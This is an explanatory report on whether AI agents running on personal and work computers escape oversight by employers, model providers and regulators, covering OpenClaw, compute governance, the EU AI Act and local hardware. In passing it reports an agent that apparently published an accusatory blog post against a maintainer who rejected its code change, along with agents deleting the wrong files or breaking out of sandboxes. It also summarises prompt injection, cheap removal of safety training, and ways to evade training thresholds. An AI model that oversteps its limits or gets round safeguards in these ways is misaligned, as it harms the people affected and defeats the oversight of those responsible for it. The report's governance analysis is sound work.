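# AI agents on laptops and developer machines: do they escape organizational oversight?

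## How an AI agent runs on a personal or work computer, and who can see it

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A local agent is one that runs on an endpoint, meaning a device a person works on, such as a laptop, desktop or developer workstation. People began installing local agents in large numbers in early 2026, both on home computers and on machines their employers own. A local agent usually has the files, logins and permissions of whoever installed it.

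Three kinds of oversight might apply to a local agent. Governments can regulate AI through the chips and computing power needed to build or run it, which is called compute governance. The company that hosts a model can monitor and limit what its servers do. An employer can put security software on the devices its staff use. How far a local agent escapes each kind of oversight depends mostly on where its parts are located and whose equipment they are on.

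### The parts of a local agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, is a good example because anyone can read its code. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it under another name in November 2025, and a non-profit foundation now looks after it. Users talk to it through chat apps they already have, such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack.

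By May 2026, OpenClaw had over 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, the sixth-highest count there. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest more than use. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a press figure of over 220,000 deployed copies. The OpenClaw project credits 933 contributors with version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026. *v2026.10.1* followed in October.

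The model takes in text and returns text. To open a file or a network connection, it must return a structured request for the surrounding program to run a tool. A hosted-model local agent uses a model on a provider's servers, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. A fully local agent runs its model on hardware the user controls, which requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

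The program surrounding the model is called the runtime. It gathers the text for the model, sends it, runs any tools requested in the reply, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply indicates that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit. In OpenClaw, a long-running process called the gateway also maintains the connections to chat apps and starts a run whenever a message arrives or a scheduled job is due, so the agent can work while its owner is asleep.

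Tools are functions the agent can execute, such as reading a file, running a shell command, driving a browser or sending an email. OpenClaw adds skills, which are folders of written instructions for combining tools, sometimes with scripts included. According to *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agent by default inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it and can reach any file that account can open. Owners can confine the tools to a sandbox, an isolated environment with a restricted view of the machine. This is optional, and without it the tools run directly on the computer, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*.

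The model keeps nothing between sessions, so the agent's memory is stored in files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes these as plain Markdown files, with one for the owner's preferences, one for lasting facts, and others for dated daily notes. The runtime loads the first two at the start of a session. A background job, on by default, adds items from the daily notes to the file of lasting facts. The owner can read and correct all of these files in a text editor.

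An agent also uses credentials, including keys for the hosted model, tokens for Slack or WhatsApp, and sign-ins to other services. OpenClaw keeps most of them in one folder in the user's home directory, and OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises users to assume that anything in that folder may contain secrets. Tight file permissions keep out other people with accounts on the machine, but not other programs that the owner runs.

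### One task from start to finish

Suppose an employee sends her agent this request over Telegram: "Read the renewal notes in my Documents folder, look up when that customer's contract ends in our sales database, and send the date to Maria on Slack." The run goes roughly as follows, based on OpenClaw's *Agent loop* and the execution model that Pirch and colleagues describe.

1. The message passes through Telegram's servers to the gateway on her laptop. The gateway checks the sender; on default settings a stranger would get a pairing code and nothing more.
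2. The runtime builds a prompt from the agent's instruction files, its memory, the descriptions of available tools and skills, the earlier conversation and the new message. It sends all of this to the model.
3. The model returns a request to read a file at a given path. The runtime checks that the request is well formed, reads the file with the employee's own permissions and appends the text to the running list of messages.
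4. The runtime sends the whole list back, notes included. This time the model returns a query for the sales database, and the runtime makes it with the stored credential. The database records a query from the employee's account.
5. The contract date joins the list, the list goes to the model again, and the model returns a request to send a Slack message. The job came in through Telegram and leaves through Slack, which OpenClaw's *Security* confirms is possible by default for agents that have the messaging tool.
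6. After a fourth call the model returns a closing reply. The gateway delivers it on Telegram and the runtime saves a transcript to disk.

The agent can reach the Documents folder in step 3 even though that folder is outside its workspace, the folder where it normally operates. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, the workspace is only a default starting point, and the agent can use a full path to reach other places on the machine unless the owner has turned sandboxing on.

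The repeated sending matters more for oversight. Maria needed one date, but a hosted model would have received the full renewal notes, the database result and whatever was in the memory files. IMDA warns that users may not realise how much of their files and email goes to the model provider, because the runtime sends it automatically.

### Why people want one

The access that worries security staff is also what makes the agent useful. OpenClaw's own examples are domestic. In one, an agent watches an inbox for messages from the children's school and sends an alert when homework is due. In another, it finds a receipt to tell a brother which iPad somebody bought for their father. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes office versions, such as turning recent conversations into a to-do list and scheduling the meetings on it. A browser chatbot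 without access to the inbox or calendar would need its user to paste everything in by hand.

Setup has also become easy. The version 2.0 installer uses what is already on the computer, including existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions. NVIDIA, the chip maker, estimates that installation with a local model takes 30 minutes, not counting the model download. Some users want control. They can switch models, edit the memory and change the code, and no single company can withdraw the product.

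Privacy and cost are mainly reasons for going fully local. Docker, a software company, advertises this arrangement as "No API keys, no cloud costs, fully private", and OpenClaw's *Local models* ranks running only local models as the strongest option for privacy. This may well be the more careful choice for someone handling client files or unreleased code.

It is less certain that running a model locally saves money. OpenClaw's maintainers recommended about $30,000 of hardware for comfortable use in May 2026, although NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* now suggests models for graphics cards with as little as 12 gigabytes of memory. Local models also bypass the safety filters that providers run on their servers. OpenClaw's maintainers list this as a hazard, though some users presumably see it as a benefit.

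### Who can see what

What an employer can observe depends first on whether the device is managed, meaning enrolled in the organization's administration and security tools. Employers mostly use two kinds of tool to observe managed devices.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records activity on a device, raises alerts and can stop processes. It typically logs which programs start, what started them, which files they change and which network addresses they contact. Security staff read the results on a central console.

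Mobile device management (MDM) software enrols devices, sets their configuration and controls which applications they may run. Despite the name, it also covers laptops and desktops. Administrators use it, for example, to require disk encryption or to install and remove programs remotely.

Crossing the two kinds of device with the two places a model can run gives four cases.

| | Model provider | Employer's network | Employer's device tools | Regulator |
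|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model, managed device** | Every prompt, with file contents and tool results | Connections to the provider and other services; contents only if a proxy decrypts them | The agent's processes, commands and files; transcripts on disk | No live view; may seek records from provider and employer |
| **Hosted model, unmanaged device** | The same | Nothing from a home connection | Nothing | May seek the provider's records |
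| **Local model, managed device** | Nothing, unless the agent falls back to a hosted model | The model download and the tools' traffic, but no prompts | As with a hosted model, plus the model's own files and process | May seek the employer's records |
| **Local model, unmanaged device** | Nothing, with the same exception | Nothing from a home connection | Nothing | No host and no device records to ask for |

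These entries show what each party could observe by ordinary means, not whether anyone would recognise an agent in it.

"Model provider" means whoever runs the model's servers, who may not be the company that made the app. Anthropic's *User identity and local data* covers a third-party configuration of the Claude desktop app that uses no Anthropic account and keeps no conversation history in the cloud. The prompts still go to the model provider.

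Encryption hides the content of a request to a hosted model, but anyone monitoring the network can still see its destination, timing and size. IMDA recommends sending an agent's outbound requests through a proxy, which can inspect and log them. Prompts to a local model may never reach the network, because the model server commonly listens on 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself. Once an unmanaged laptop joins the office Wi-Fi or the company's VPN, the company can see roughly the same network traffic from it as from a managed laptop.

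The fullest record is on the device. OpenClaw's transcripts can contain file contents, command output and pasted passwords, and any person or program with access to the disk can read them. The Claude desktop app does not itself encrypt the conversations it stores. Administrators of the machine can read them, but other standard accounts cannot. An employer that administers a laptop could therefore reconstruct much of what an agent did there, if it knew where to look and the user had not deleted the files. OpenClaw's running logs are easier to lose, since IMDA notes that they go by default to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart.

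Even when an employee uses an unmanaged device, the employer still has the logs of its own services. In the example above, the sales database and Slack would both have a log entry even if the agent ran on a home computer. But the database entry would be under the employee's name and might not show that a program made the query. IMDA's advice to give agents their own accounts would fix this, but only for employees who have told their employer that they use an agent.

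An agent that uses a local model can still send data to outside companies. OpenClaw's maintainers advise people with local models to keep hosted ones configured as fallbacks, so if the local server crashes, the next prompt and everything in it can go to a provider. Telegram and Slack also keep the messages that pass through them, even when the model is local.

A regulator cannot directly see what the agent does in any of the four cases and has to rely on other people's records. When the model is hosted, the company hosting it holds some. When the agent runs entirely on an unmanaged device, the only other parties that might have records are the hardware seller and the publisher of the open-weight model, and neither ordinarily learns what a particular user's agent did.

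### Two meanings of "escape"

People who say that local agents escape oversight may mean that staff run agents their employer cannot see ("hidden use") or that an agent acts outside the limits set for it ("overstepping").

Hidden use depends on who runs an agent and on which machine. If an employee connects an agent on her home computer to the company's Slack, that use is hidden from her employer, even if the agent does exactly what she asks. Hidden use overlaps with shadow AI, the usual term for AI tools that people use for work without the organization's approval. They differ because the security team may have a full view of an unapproved agent on a managed laptop, while an approved agent may run on a machine that nobody monitors.

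It is often unclear what limits an OpenClaw agent was under, so it can be hard to tell whether it overstepped them. Some limits are only written instructions. An owner can write "ask me before sending anything" into the agent's files, but Pirch and colleagues point out that such text merely guides the model and that later text can override it. The later text may come from an attacker who plants instructions in a web page or an email for the agent to read, a technique called prompt injection. Software enforces other limits, for example through a sandbox or an approval step outside the model's control. An agent that disregards a written instruction and an agent that breaks out of a sandbox have both overstepped, but the sandbox case is much stronger evidence that technical controls fail.

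Willison (2026) describes a case that shows how hard it can be to judge whether an agent has overstepped. A GitHub account apparently running on OpenClaw proposed a small change to Matplotlib, a charting library for Python. When Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, closed the proposal, the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. That looks like overstepping, but one can't be sure without knowing what the account's owner had told it to do.

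Evidence about local agents should be sorted by whether it concerns hidden use, overstepping, or both. A survey of employees who use unapproved agents measures only hidden use, while a laboratory test in which an agent defeats its sandbox is evidence only about overstepping. Some incidents involve both, as when an agent that nobody at the company knew about deletes the wrong files. Enrolling the laptop in MDM might have revealed that agent, but would not by itself have made it follow its instructions.

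## Theory and law: what rules on computing power and deployment assume

Most proposals for regulating AI target either computing power or deployment. Compute governance focuses on the chips and data centres that developers need. Deployment-based governance puts duties on the companies that host a model and on whoever uses it. Researchers developed both approaches mainly with data centres in mind. Local agents are hard to fit into either one because the agent's program, and sometimes its model, runs on an off-the-shelf computer.

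### The case for regulating chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is still the standard case for compute governance. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Four properties make AI computing easier to regulate than the other inputs to a model.

Computing power is detectable because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of linked chips in a building that can cover several football fields. One Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, which nobody can do with a published file. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they are. Its supply chain is also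 concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

A government could use these properties to see who is building powerful models, to steer chips towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules by cutting off access. Sastry and colleagues discuss several options, including an international register of AI chips and a requirement for cloud companies to report very large training runs.

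"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" deliberately leaves out personal computing. It defines "AI chips" as high-end chips for data centres, and the first of its five guardrails is to exclude small-scale AI computing from governance. Monitoring ordinary people's computers would expose their private lives and concentrate power in whoever did the monitoring. The paper estimates that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. It acknowledges that compute governance could not reliably reach the hardware needed to run a few copies of a small model.

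It is already known that these rules miss laptops, and this is part of the argument for them. Running one copy of a model takes little computing power, and anyone can share published weights (the trained parameters), so regulators will never find every deployment. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulators also have to act while the model is still in development.

Controlling computing power works for a model whose weights stay with its developer, but much less well once the developer publishes them. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. They note that the comparison fails in one respect, because information about how to design a nuclear weapon often isn't enough to obtain one, while published weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive step of training a model.

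The four properties look quite different depending on where an agent's model runs.

| Property | Hosted-model local agent | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Detectable** | The provider's data centre is; the laptop running the tools is not | No, it looks like any other busy computer |
| **Excludable** | The provider can refuse requests or close the account | Only someone with control of the device can stop it |
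| **Quantifiable** | The provider counts tokens for billing | The chip's speed is public, but nobody outside meters its use |
| **Concentrated supply** | A few companies host the leading models | A few companies make the chips, and they sell them to the general public |

In early 2024 the gaps in the right-hand column seemed tolerable because household hardware could not run leading models efficiently at scale. Sastry and colleagues expected the gaps to widen as chips and algorithms improved. They suggested using the computing power that society can govern to build defences against risks from the rest. This is a reasonable way to cope with unsupervised local models, but it gives nobody oversight of them.

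### What a training threshold counts

Laws that use computing power as a trigger usually count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives the two figures that matter in the EU. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and classifies it as posing systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. European Commission guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model which can generate language or images is "general-purpose", a category with lighter duties.

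A simple calculation shows how far a personal computer is from the higher figure. Suppose it runs a model with 32 billion parameters that produces 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter.

- Each token takes 2 × 32 billion = 6.4 × 10^10 operations.
- Each second takes 50 times that, or 3.2 × 10^12 operations.
- Reaching 10^25 operations takes about 3.1 × 10^12 seconds, or 99,000 years.

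This figure leaves out the tokens the model reads, and an agent reads a lot because the runtime keeps resending the whole list of messages. If the agent reads ten tokens for every one it writes, and reuses no computation between calls, the figure falls to about 9,000 years. The number of machines has a larger effect, since about 100,000 of them writing without a break would together perform 10^25 operations in a year.

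But even that total would not trigger the threshold, which counts only the computing power used for training. The threshold applies once, to the developer, normally before anyone can download the model. Running an agent on a laptop afterward, even continuously, adds nothing to the count.

Many models that fit on a personal computer will not have crossed the threshold in training either. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, but only about 520 billion to reach 10^23. A model of this size could therefore count as general-purpose while staying well below the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Gomes likewise expects models that can run locally to fall below the thresholds for the most substantial duties.

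Changes users make to a model after downloading it can matter more than its size. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Removing a model's safety training costs little compared with a modification that meets that test. Gomes cites an experiment that removed it with ten training examples for less than $0.20, and Sastry and colleagues cite another that removed it from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics processor. The $0.20 experiment used a hosted model that customers were allowed to retrain, so this weakness isn't unique to local models. However, a host can withdraw its retraining service, which isn't possible for a model file on a laptop.

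Thresholds also don't account for what a model gains from the software around it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU threshold, a revoked US order and the UK's non-statutory approach, and found that none of them addresses inference (running a trained model). A modest model can do much more when a program lets it use tools, keep a memory and try repeatedly. Those additions are most of what turns a model into an agent, and with a local agent they are all on the user's machine.

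### Evading the rules in training and in use

A developer who wants to avoid a training threshold has to hide the training run itself. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates what this would cost. In its scenario, a well-funded developer splits the work between small sites connected over ordinary 100-megabit internet. Each site has no more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips, which keeps it below the strictest registration limit in the literature. The sites train separately for a number of steps, then exchange compressed updates.

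The hardware would cost $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in one proposed international agreement. It would cost $31 million at the EU's threshold of 10^25 and $3.8 billion at California's threshold of 10^26. The developer would also get a worse model than the operation count suggests. The $3.8 billion run would produce a model about as good as one an ordinary data centre could train with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth as many. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments, so the estimates for the cheaper runs are probably more reliable than the estimate for the most expensive one.

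Even at the EU threshold, Rahman's evader would need 34 sites and 544 data-centre chips to train a model. A person with a fully local agent downloads a model that somebody else has trained, perhaps in full compliance with the law, and so has no training rule to evade. Rahman recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblower protection and registration of clusters by memory as well as speed. All of these could work perfectly without revealing any local agents.

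The two kinds of evasion are connected if a developer trains a model in secret and then publishes it. People could then run agents on a model that had skipped the safety evaluations the law requires. That would be a reason to worry about agents overstepping, since nobody outside the developer would have checked the model's behavior. It would not affect whether an employer can see the agents.

### Hosting companies as record keepers and off-switches

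If regulators can't watch every user, they might rely on the companies whose servers run AI systems. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose this role for compute providers, the companies that rent out data-centre hardware. They compare these providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and block some transactions. Compute providers would secure the models on their servers, record who uses how much computing power, check customers' claims, and cut off customers who break the rules. They could also, for example, disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

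Providers already collect much of the information for billing. They know how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can probably tell a training run from ordinary use of a finished model. They can't tell what data the customer trained on without access to the customer's code and files. Heim and colleagues think a limited set of records would be enough to enforce thresholds without that access.

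But their proposal does not directly cover a local agent that uses a hosted model, because it excludes services that offer ready-made models. They add that similar powers could help if governments chose to regulate those services. The employee's agent in the Slack example is a customer of a model provider, which may in turn rent its hardware from a compute provider. The compute provider would mostly see the model provider's total load, since only the model provider receives this agent's individual requests.

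The US federal government no longer has the scheme that Heim and colleagues used as their main example. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. Another order revoked it in January 2025.

Ansari examines what regulators could require while a model is running. The paper lists twenty mechanisms, of which six monitor use, seven verify that records are true and seven enforce limits. Fifteen build on commercial systems that a major provider already runs. Several of these apply directly to local agents that use a hosted model. Providers count the tokens in each request, link requests to an account, filter outputs, limit how fast a customer can send requests, and suspend accounts. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period on Vertex AI is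 90 days, so an investigator would often have records to request.

The figure "fifteen of twenty" means only that the underlying product exists in those fifteen cases. Ansari is clear that a complete, trustworthy governance mechanism needs more. For instance, providers already publish the results of capability tests, but none signs them in a way an outsider could verify. One author assigned the ratings, using documentation from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon). A second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

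Local agents also weaken one of the fifteen in particular, the sandboxing of tools. Of the four providers, only OpenAI offers its own isolated environment as a finished product. Anthropic provides descriptions of its shell and text-editing tools, which customers must run in their own environment. With a local agent, that is usually the employee's laptop. A provider can train its model not to request that a folder be deleted, or block the reply containing the request. Once the reply has reached the laptop, only software there can stop the deletion.

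A bigger problem for employers is that a provider's oversight doesn't give them any oversight of their own. Suppose an employee connects an agent to her personal Claude or ChatGPT subscription and uses it for work. The provider receives every prompt, including the company's documents, and can stop serving the agent at any time. But it has no particular reason to know who employs her, and the mechanisms above would not lead it to inform her employer. Hosting controls may therefore help considerably with an agent that oversteps without making hidden use any easier for the employer to detect.

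Closing an account does not always stop an agent. OpenClaw lets its owner switch to another provider or to a local model, and the new model can continue with the same memory files and credentials. Several providers would have to act together to shut out a determined user, and even then they could not stop that user from running a model already on the disk.

### The fully local case

Ansari treats local deployment as a limit on what these mechanisms cover and does not rate it separately. An open-weight model running on a consumer machine without network supervision has "no shared monitoring substrate at all". Token counts and logs may still exist on the machine, but the user can switch them off and no outside company holds a copy.

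In the paper's ratings, thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources, such as a casual misuser of a chatbot. None is rated adequate against a state that deploys its own models, and seventeen are rated inadequate. This is mainly because most of the mechanisms depend on a cooperative platform, and the state runs its own servers. A hobbyist with a fully local agent has none of a state's other resources, but she also runs the agent on her own hardware. She is the user, the host and, if she retrains the model, its modifier.

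For such cases Ansari falls back on controls in the chips, which an earlier companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), assesses. Cloud companies' records are usable today but do not cover computers on a customer's own premises. Chips that meter their own AI work would extend further, but they need more research. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, followed by 4 more years before enough of the new chips are in use.

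Gomes also favours controls at the chip level, and lists older hardware and civil liberties among the problems to solve. Both seem especially hard for laptops. People keep them for years, and Sastry and colleagues excluded consumer hardware to avoid having chips report on their owners' computing. Research on hosted models thus leaves the fully local case to hardware controls, but the leading work on those controls advises against applying them to consumer machines, so the gap is partly deliberate.

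### Where local use still depends on other people

Even a fully local agent depends on others, because its owner has to get the weights and the software to run them, and both come from few places. Popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio use llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) analysed 7,681 accepted code contributions made to llama.cpp between March 2023 and March 2026, along with company statements and developers' discussions.

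Independent contributors wrote about 65% of the accepted changes to the software in the early months and about 30% by 2026. Hardware companies, model makers and the core team took over much of the rest. In February 2026 the founding team joined Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for downloading open-weight models. Hugging Face now hosts the model files and employs the software's core maintainers, and the software includes tools for downloading and converting models from its site. Lee and colleagues call this close to an "obligatory passage point". They also cite earlier work suggesting that model-sharing sites, with outside analytic help, could act as fair and proportionate access points for regulators.

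This is a serious reply to the claim that nobody can govern local models. A regulator could ask a download site to remove a model whose safety training has been stripped out, or to record who downloads the most capable models. The maintainers of software that runs models could make a dangerous one harder to use by declining to support its format. Hugging Face had over two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Checking them all would be a large job, but far fewer are popular.

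A download site can restrict a model only when someone downloads it. Its operators cannot see what the agent does afterwards or recall the copies. Anyone may also copy llama.cpp's code and maintain a separate version. The study's contribution counts measure engineering work, so they are better evidence of who shapes the software than of how many users would accept a restriction imposed by its maintainers. Control over distribution could reduce the number of people running the worst models, but it would not let an employer or a regulator observe a particular agent.

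Another reply is that large numbers of agents still need data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that publishing a model's weights does not by itself spread its capabilities widely, because running the model at scale takes specialised hardware that most people cannot afford. A criminal group that wants to run a million copies of a strong model at once probably has to rent or build a data centre that a regulator can find.

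That seems right for one actor with a million agents, but it does not help when a million people each have one, because each machine is small and no single party controls them all. It also does little to protect an employer, since a single agent with a salesperson's login can leak the customer list. Kryś and colleagues also warn that developers are working on ways to run a model across many volunteers' computers with no central operator. If this works well, even large fleets might have no obvious point at which to intervene.

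### The EU AI Act beyond its threshold

The EU AI Act also has rules for AI systems in use, and these do not depend on where a model runs. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity. Article 2(10) likewise exempts individuals from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal. A parent whose agent watches an inbox for messages from school therefore has no duties as a deployer, but the exclusion no longer applies if the parent uses that agent on the same computer to draft a client's contract.

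This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the purpose of the work, not on the machine. Nobody outside the house can tell which purpose an agent is serving, and an agent with access to both a family calendar and a work inbox may switch between personal and professional use several times a day.

The duties that would matter most for oversight apply only to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and credit assessment. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. Most office errands, such as looking up when a customer's contract ends, are not high-risk uses, so Article 26 would require nothing for them, even from an employer that knew about the agent.

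These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes employment. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the change also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for advanced models. That may well tighten supervision of the large model providers, but it does not let the office see what runs on individual laptops.

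The Act treats open-source software more lightly. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone supplies them as high-risk systems or they fall under the prohibited practices or the transparency rules. An assistant like OpenClaw, in its ordinary form, appears to qualify for this exemption. Article 53(2) also excuses developers of qualifying open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

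The exemption doesn't let a supplier avoid the Act's prohibitions by publishing the code. The Digital Omnibus adds to those prohibitions AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and the ban takes effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban is harder to enforce against someone who has already downloaded a suitable model. If the use is purely private, the Act's exclusion for individuals also applies, which leaves the case to criminal law.

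### California and New York

The American state laws on advanced AI are narrower and apply to developers. California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Rahman's summary, they must meet transparency requirements, report incidents and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the most extensive duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers of frontier models.

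Neither law makes people who run an agent at home, or their employers, responsible for overseeing it. A 32-billion-parameter model would need about 520 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^26 operations, ten times the amount needed for the EU threshold. A model small enough for a laptop is therefore unlikely to trigger these laws through its own training. The laws affect local agents mainly when the agents use a large company's hosted model, because that company must publish how it manages severe risks and report serious incidents. These requirements could reduce overstepping by the most capable models, but the legislators were not trying to address hidden use in ordinary workplaces.

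### Who answers for an employee's unapproved agent

Suppose a recruiter in Germany uses an agent on her home computer to rank job applicants for her company. The company has banned such tools and does not know she is using one. The exclusion for personal use does not apply because she is using the agent for work, and ranking applicants is a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, someone should be overseeing the agent and keeping its logs.

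The Act's definition of a deployer does not settle who the deployer is in this case. The company could say that it never used the system "under its authority" because it had banned it. The applicants could answer that the recruiter was doing the company's work and that the company acted on her ranking. The recruiter might be a deployer herself, since the definition covers individuals. The applicants' reading seems stronger, because otherwise a company could avoid its duties by banning a system and never checking whether anyone obeyed.

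Older law can also hold the company responsible. English courts have accepted since *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862) that an employer can be liable for harm an employee causes while doing the job in a way the employer had prohibited. EU data-protection law also normally treats the company as responsible for personal data that staff handle on its behalf. Disciplining the recruiter would not remove the company's own liability to the applicants.

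Article 25 of the AI Act could add to these responsibilities. Someone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, including risk management and technical documentation. If nobody supplied the assistant for ranking applicants, the recruiter may have made such a change with one sentence in a chat app, possibly on her employer's behalf.

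The model's developer is an unlikely substitute. It may have duties covering how it trained and documented the model, but it did not choose to use the model for recruitment. The provider of a hosted model has records that might help reconstruct what happened, but if the model runs on the recruiter's computer, the main evidence is files she controls, some of which may not survive a restart.

The duty to keep logs is also weakest here, because it covers only logs under the deployer's control, and a company has little control over files on an employee's home computer. The company could therefore be responsible for the ranking without having had any duty to keep the record of how the agent produced it. An employer would find it much harder to argue that logs on a laptop it manages were out of reach, so managing devices increases both its duty to keep logs and its ability to do so.

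## Measurements of what a personal computer can run

A fully local agent runs without any provider's involvement, but it is only as capable as the model on its owner's computer. The computer's memory capacity limits how large that model can be and how much text it can process at once, and memory speed limits how fast it generates text.

### Memory and speed

A model's parameters are numbers, and at full precision each usually takes 16 bits. Quantization rounds them to shorter numbers, which saves memory at some cost in quality. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up the following:

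- 32 billion parameters × 4 bits = 128 billion bits = 16 GB
- 1 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 4 trillion bits = 500 GB

The 32-billion-parameter model fits on NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory that sold for under $2,500 in 2025. The trillion-parameter model would need 16 of those cards for its weights alone. Open-weight model families often include both sizes. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) reported in *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* that the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3.8 family has 2.4 trillion parameters and that a 27-billion-parameter version runs on a home graphics card.

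The model also needs memory for intermediate results from each token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, adds up three items to work out whether a model fits on a card:

memory needed = weights + key-value cache + runtime overhead

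The estimate assumes 0.54 bytes per parameter (4-bit formats carry some extra data), 6.6 GiB of cache for about 8,000 tokens (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB) and 2 GiB of overhead. The 32-billion-parameter model then needs 16.1 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 24.7 GiB, which fits in the RTX 5090's 29.8 GiB. At 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 15 GiB and the model no longer fits.

An agent can easily reach 20,000 tokens because the runtime keeps adding tool results to the list of messages. Newer models seem to need much less cache. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, tried that model on a laptop and a small desktop machine, each with 128 GB of memory. Even mundane problems used up the default limit of 8,192 tokens, so Willison raised it to the maximum of 262,144. At Epoch AI's rate, the cache alone would have taken about 211 GiB, more than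 the memory of either machine.

Speed depends mainly on how quickly the computer can read the model's weights, since it has to read them again for every token. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* gives the model's size as about 17 GB at 4 bits and the RTX 5090's memory speed as 1.8 terabytes a second. Dividing the memory speed by the model's size gives a maximum of about 106 tokens a second, unless the software predicts several tokens at once.

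A model too big for the graphics card can still run from the computer's ordinary memory, but slowly. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model this way on two machines. The model generated 2.4 tokens a second on a 2022 desktop processor and 0.6 on a 2018 laptop-class processor. On the slower machine, the first token took 85 seconds. The paper recommends this setup for overnight work, such as summarising documents in batches.

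Mixture-of-experts models are faster because they use only some of their parameters for each token, but all the parameters still have to be in memory. InsiderLLM's *Qwen3-Coder on RTX 3090 and 3060* compared a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token with an ordinary ("dense") 27-billion-parameter model. The mixture-of-experts model generated text about five times as fast on the same graphics card, and the two tied on one of two coding tests.

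In *Does the code compile?*, Ivanov (2026) tested five models on a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory. Each model attempted each of six short programming tasks five times, and hidden tests checked the code.

| Model | File size | Tokens per second | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | 18 GB | 31 | 28 of 30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 39 | 26 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, at about 2 bits | 91 GB | 20 | 25 of 30 |
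| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | about 30 GB | 95 | 17 of 30 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B | 17 GB | 86 | 15 of 30 |

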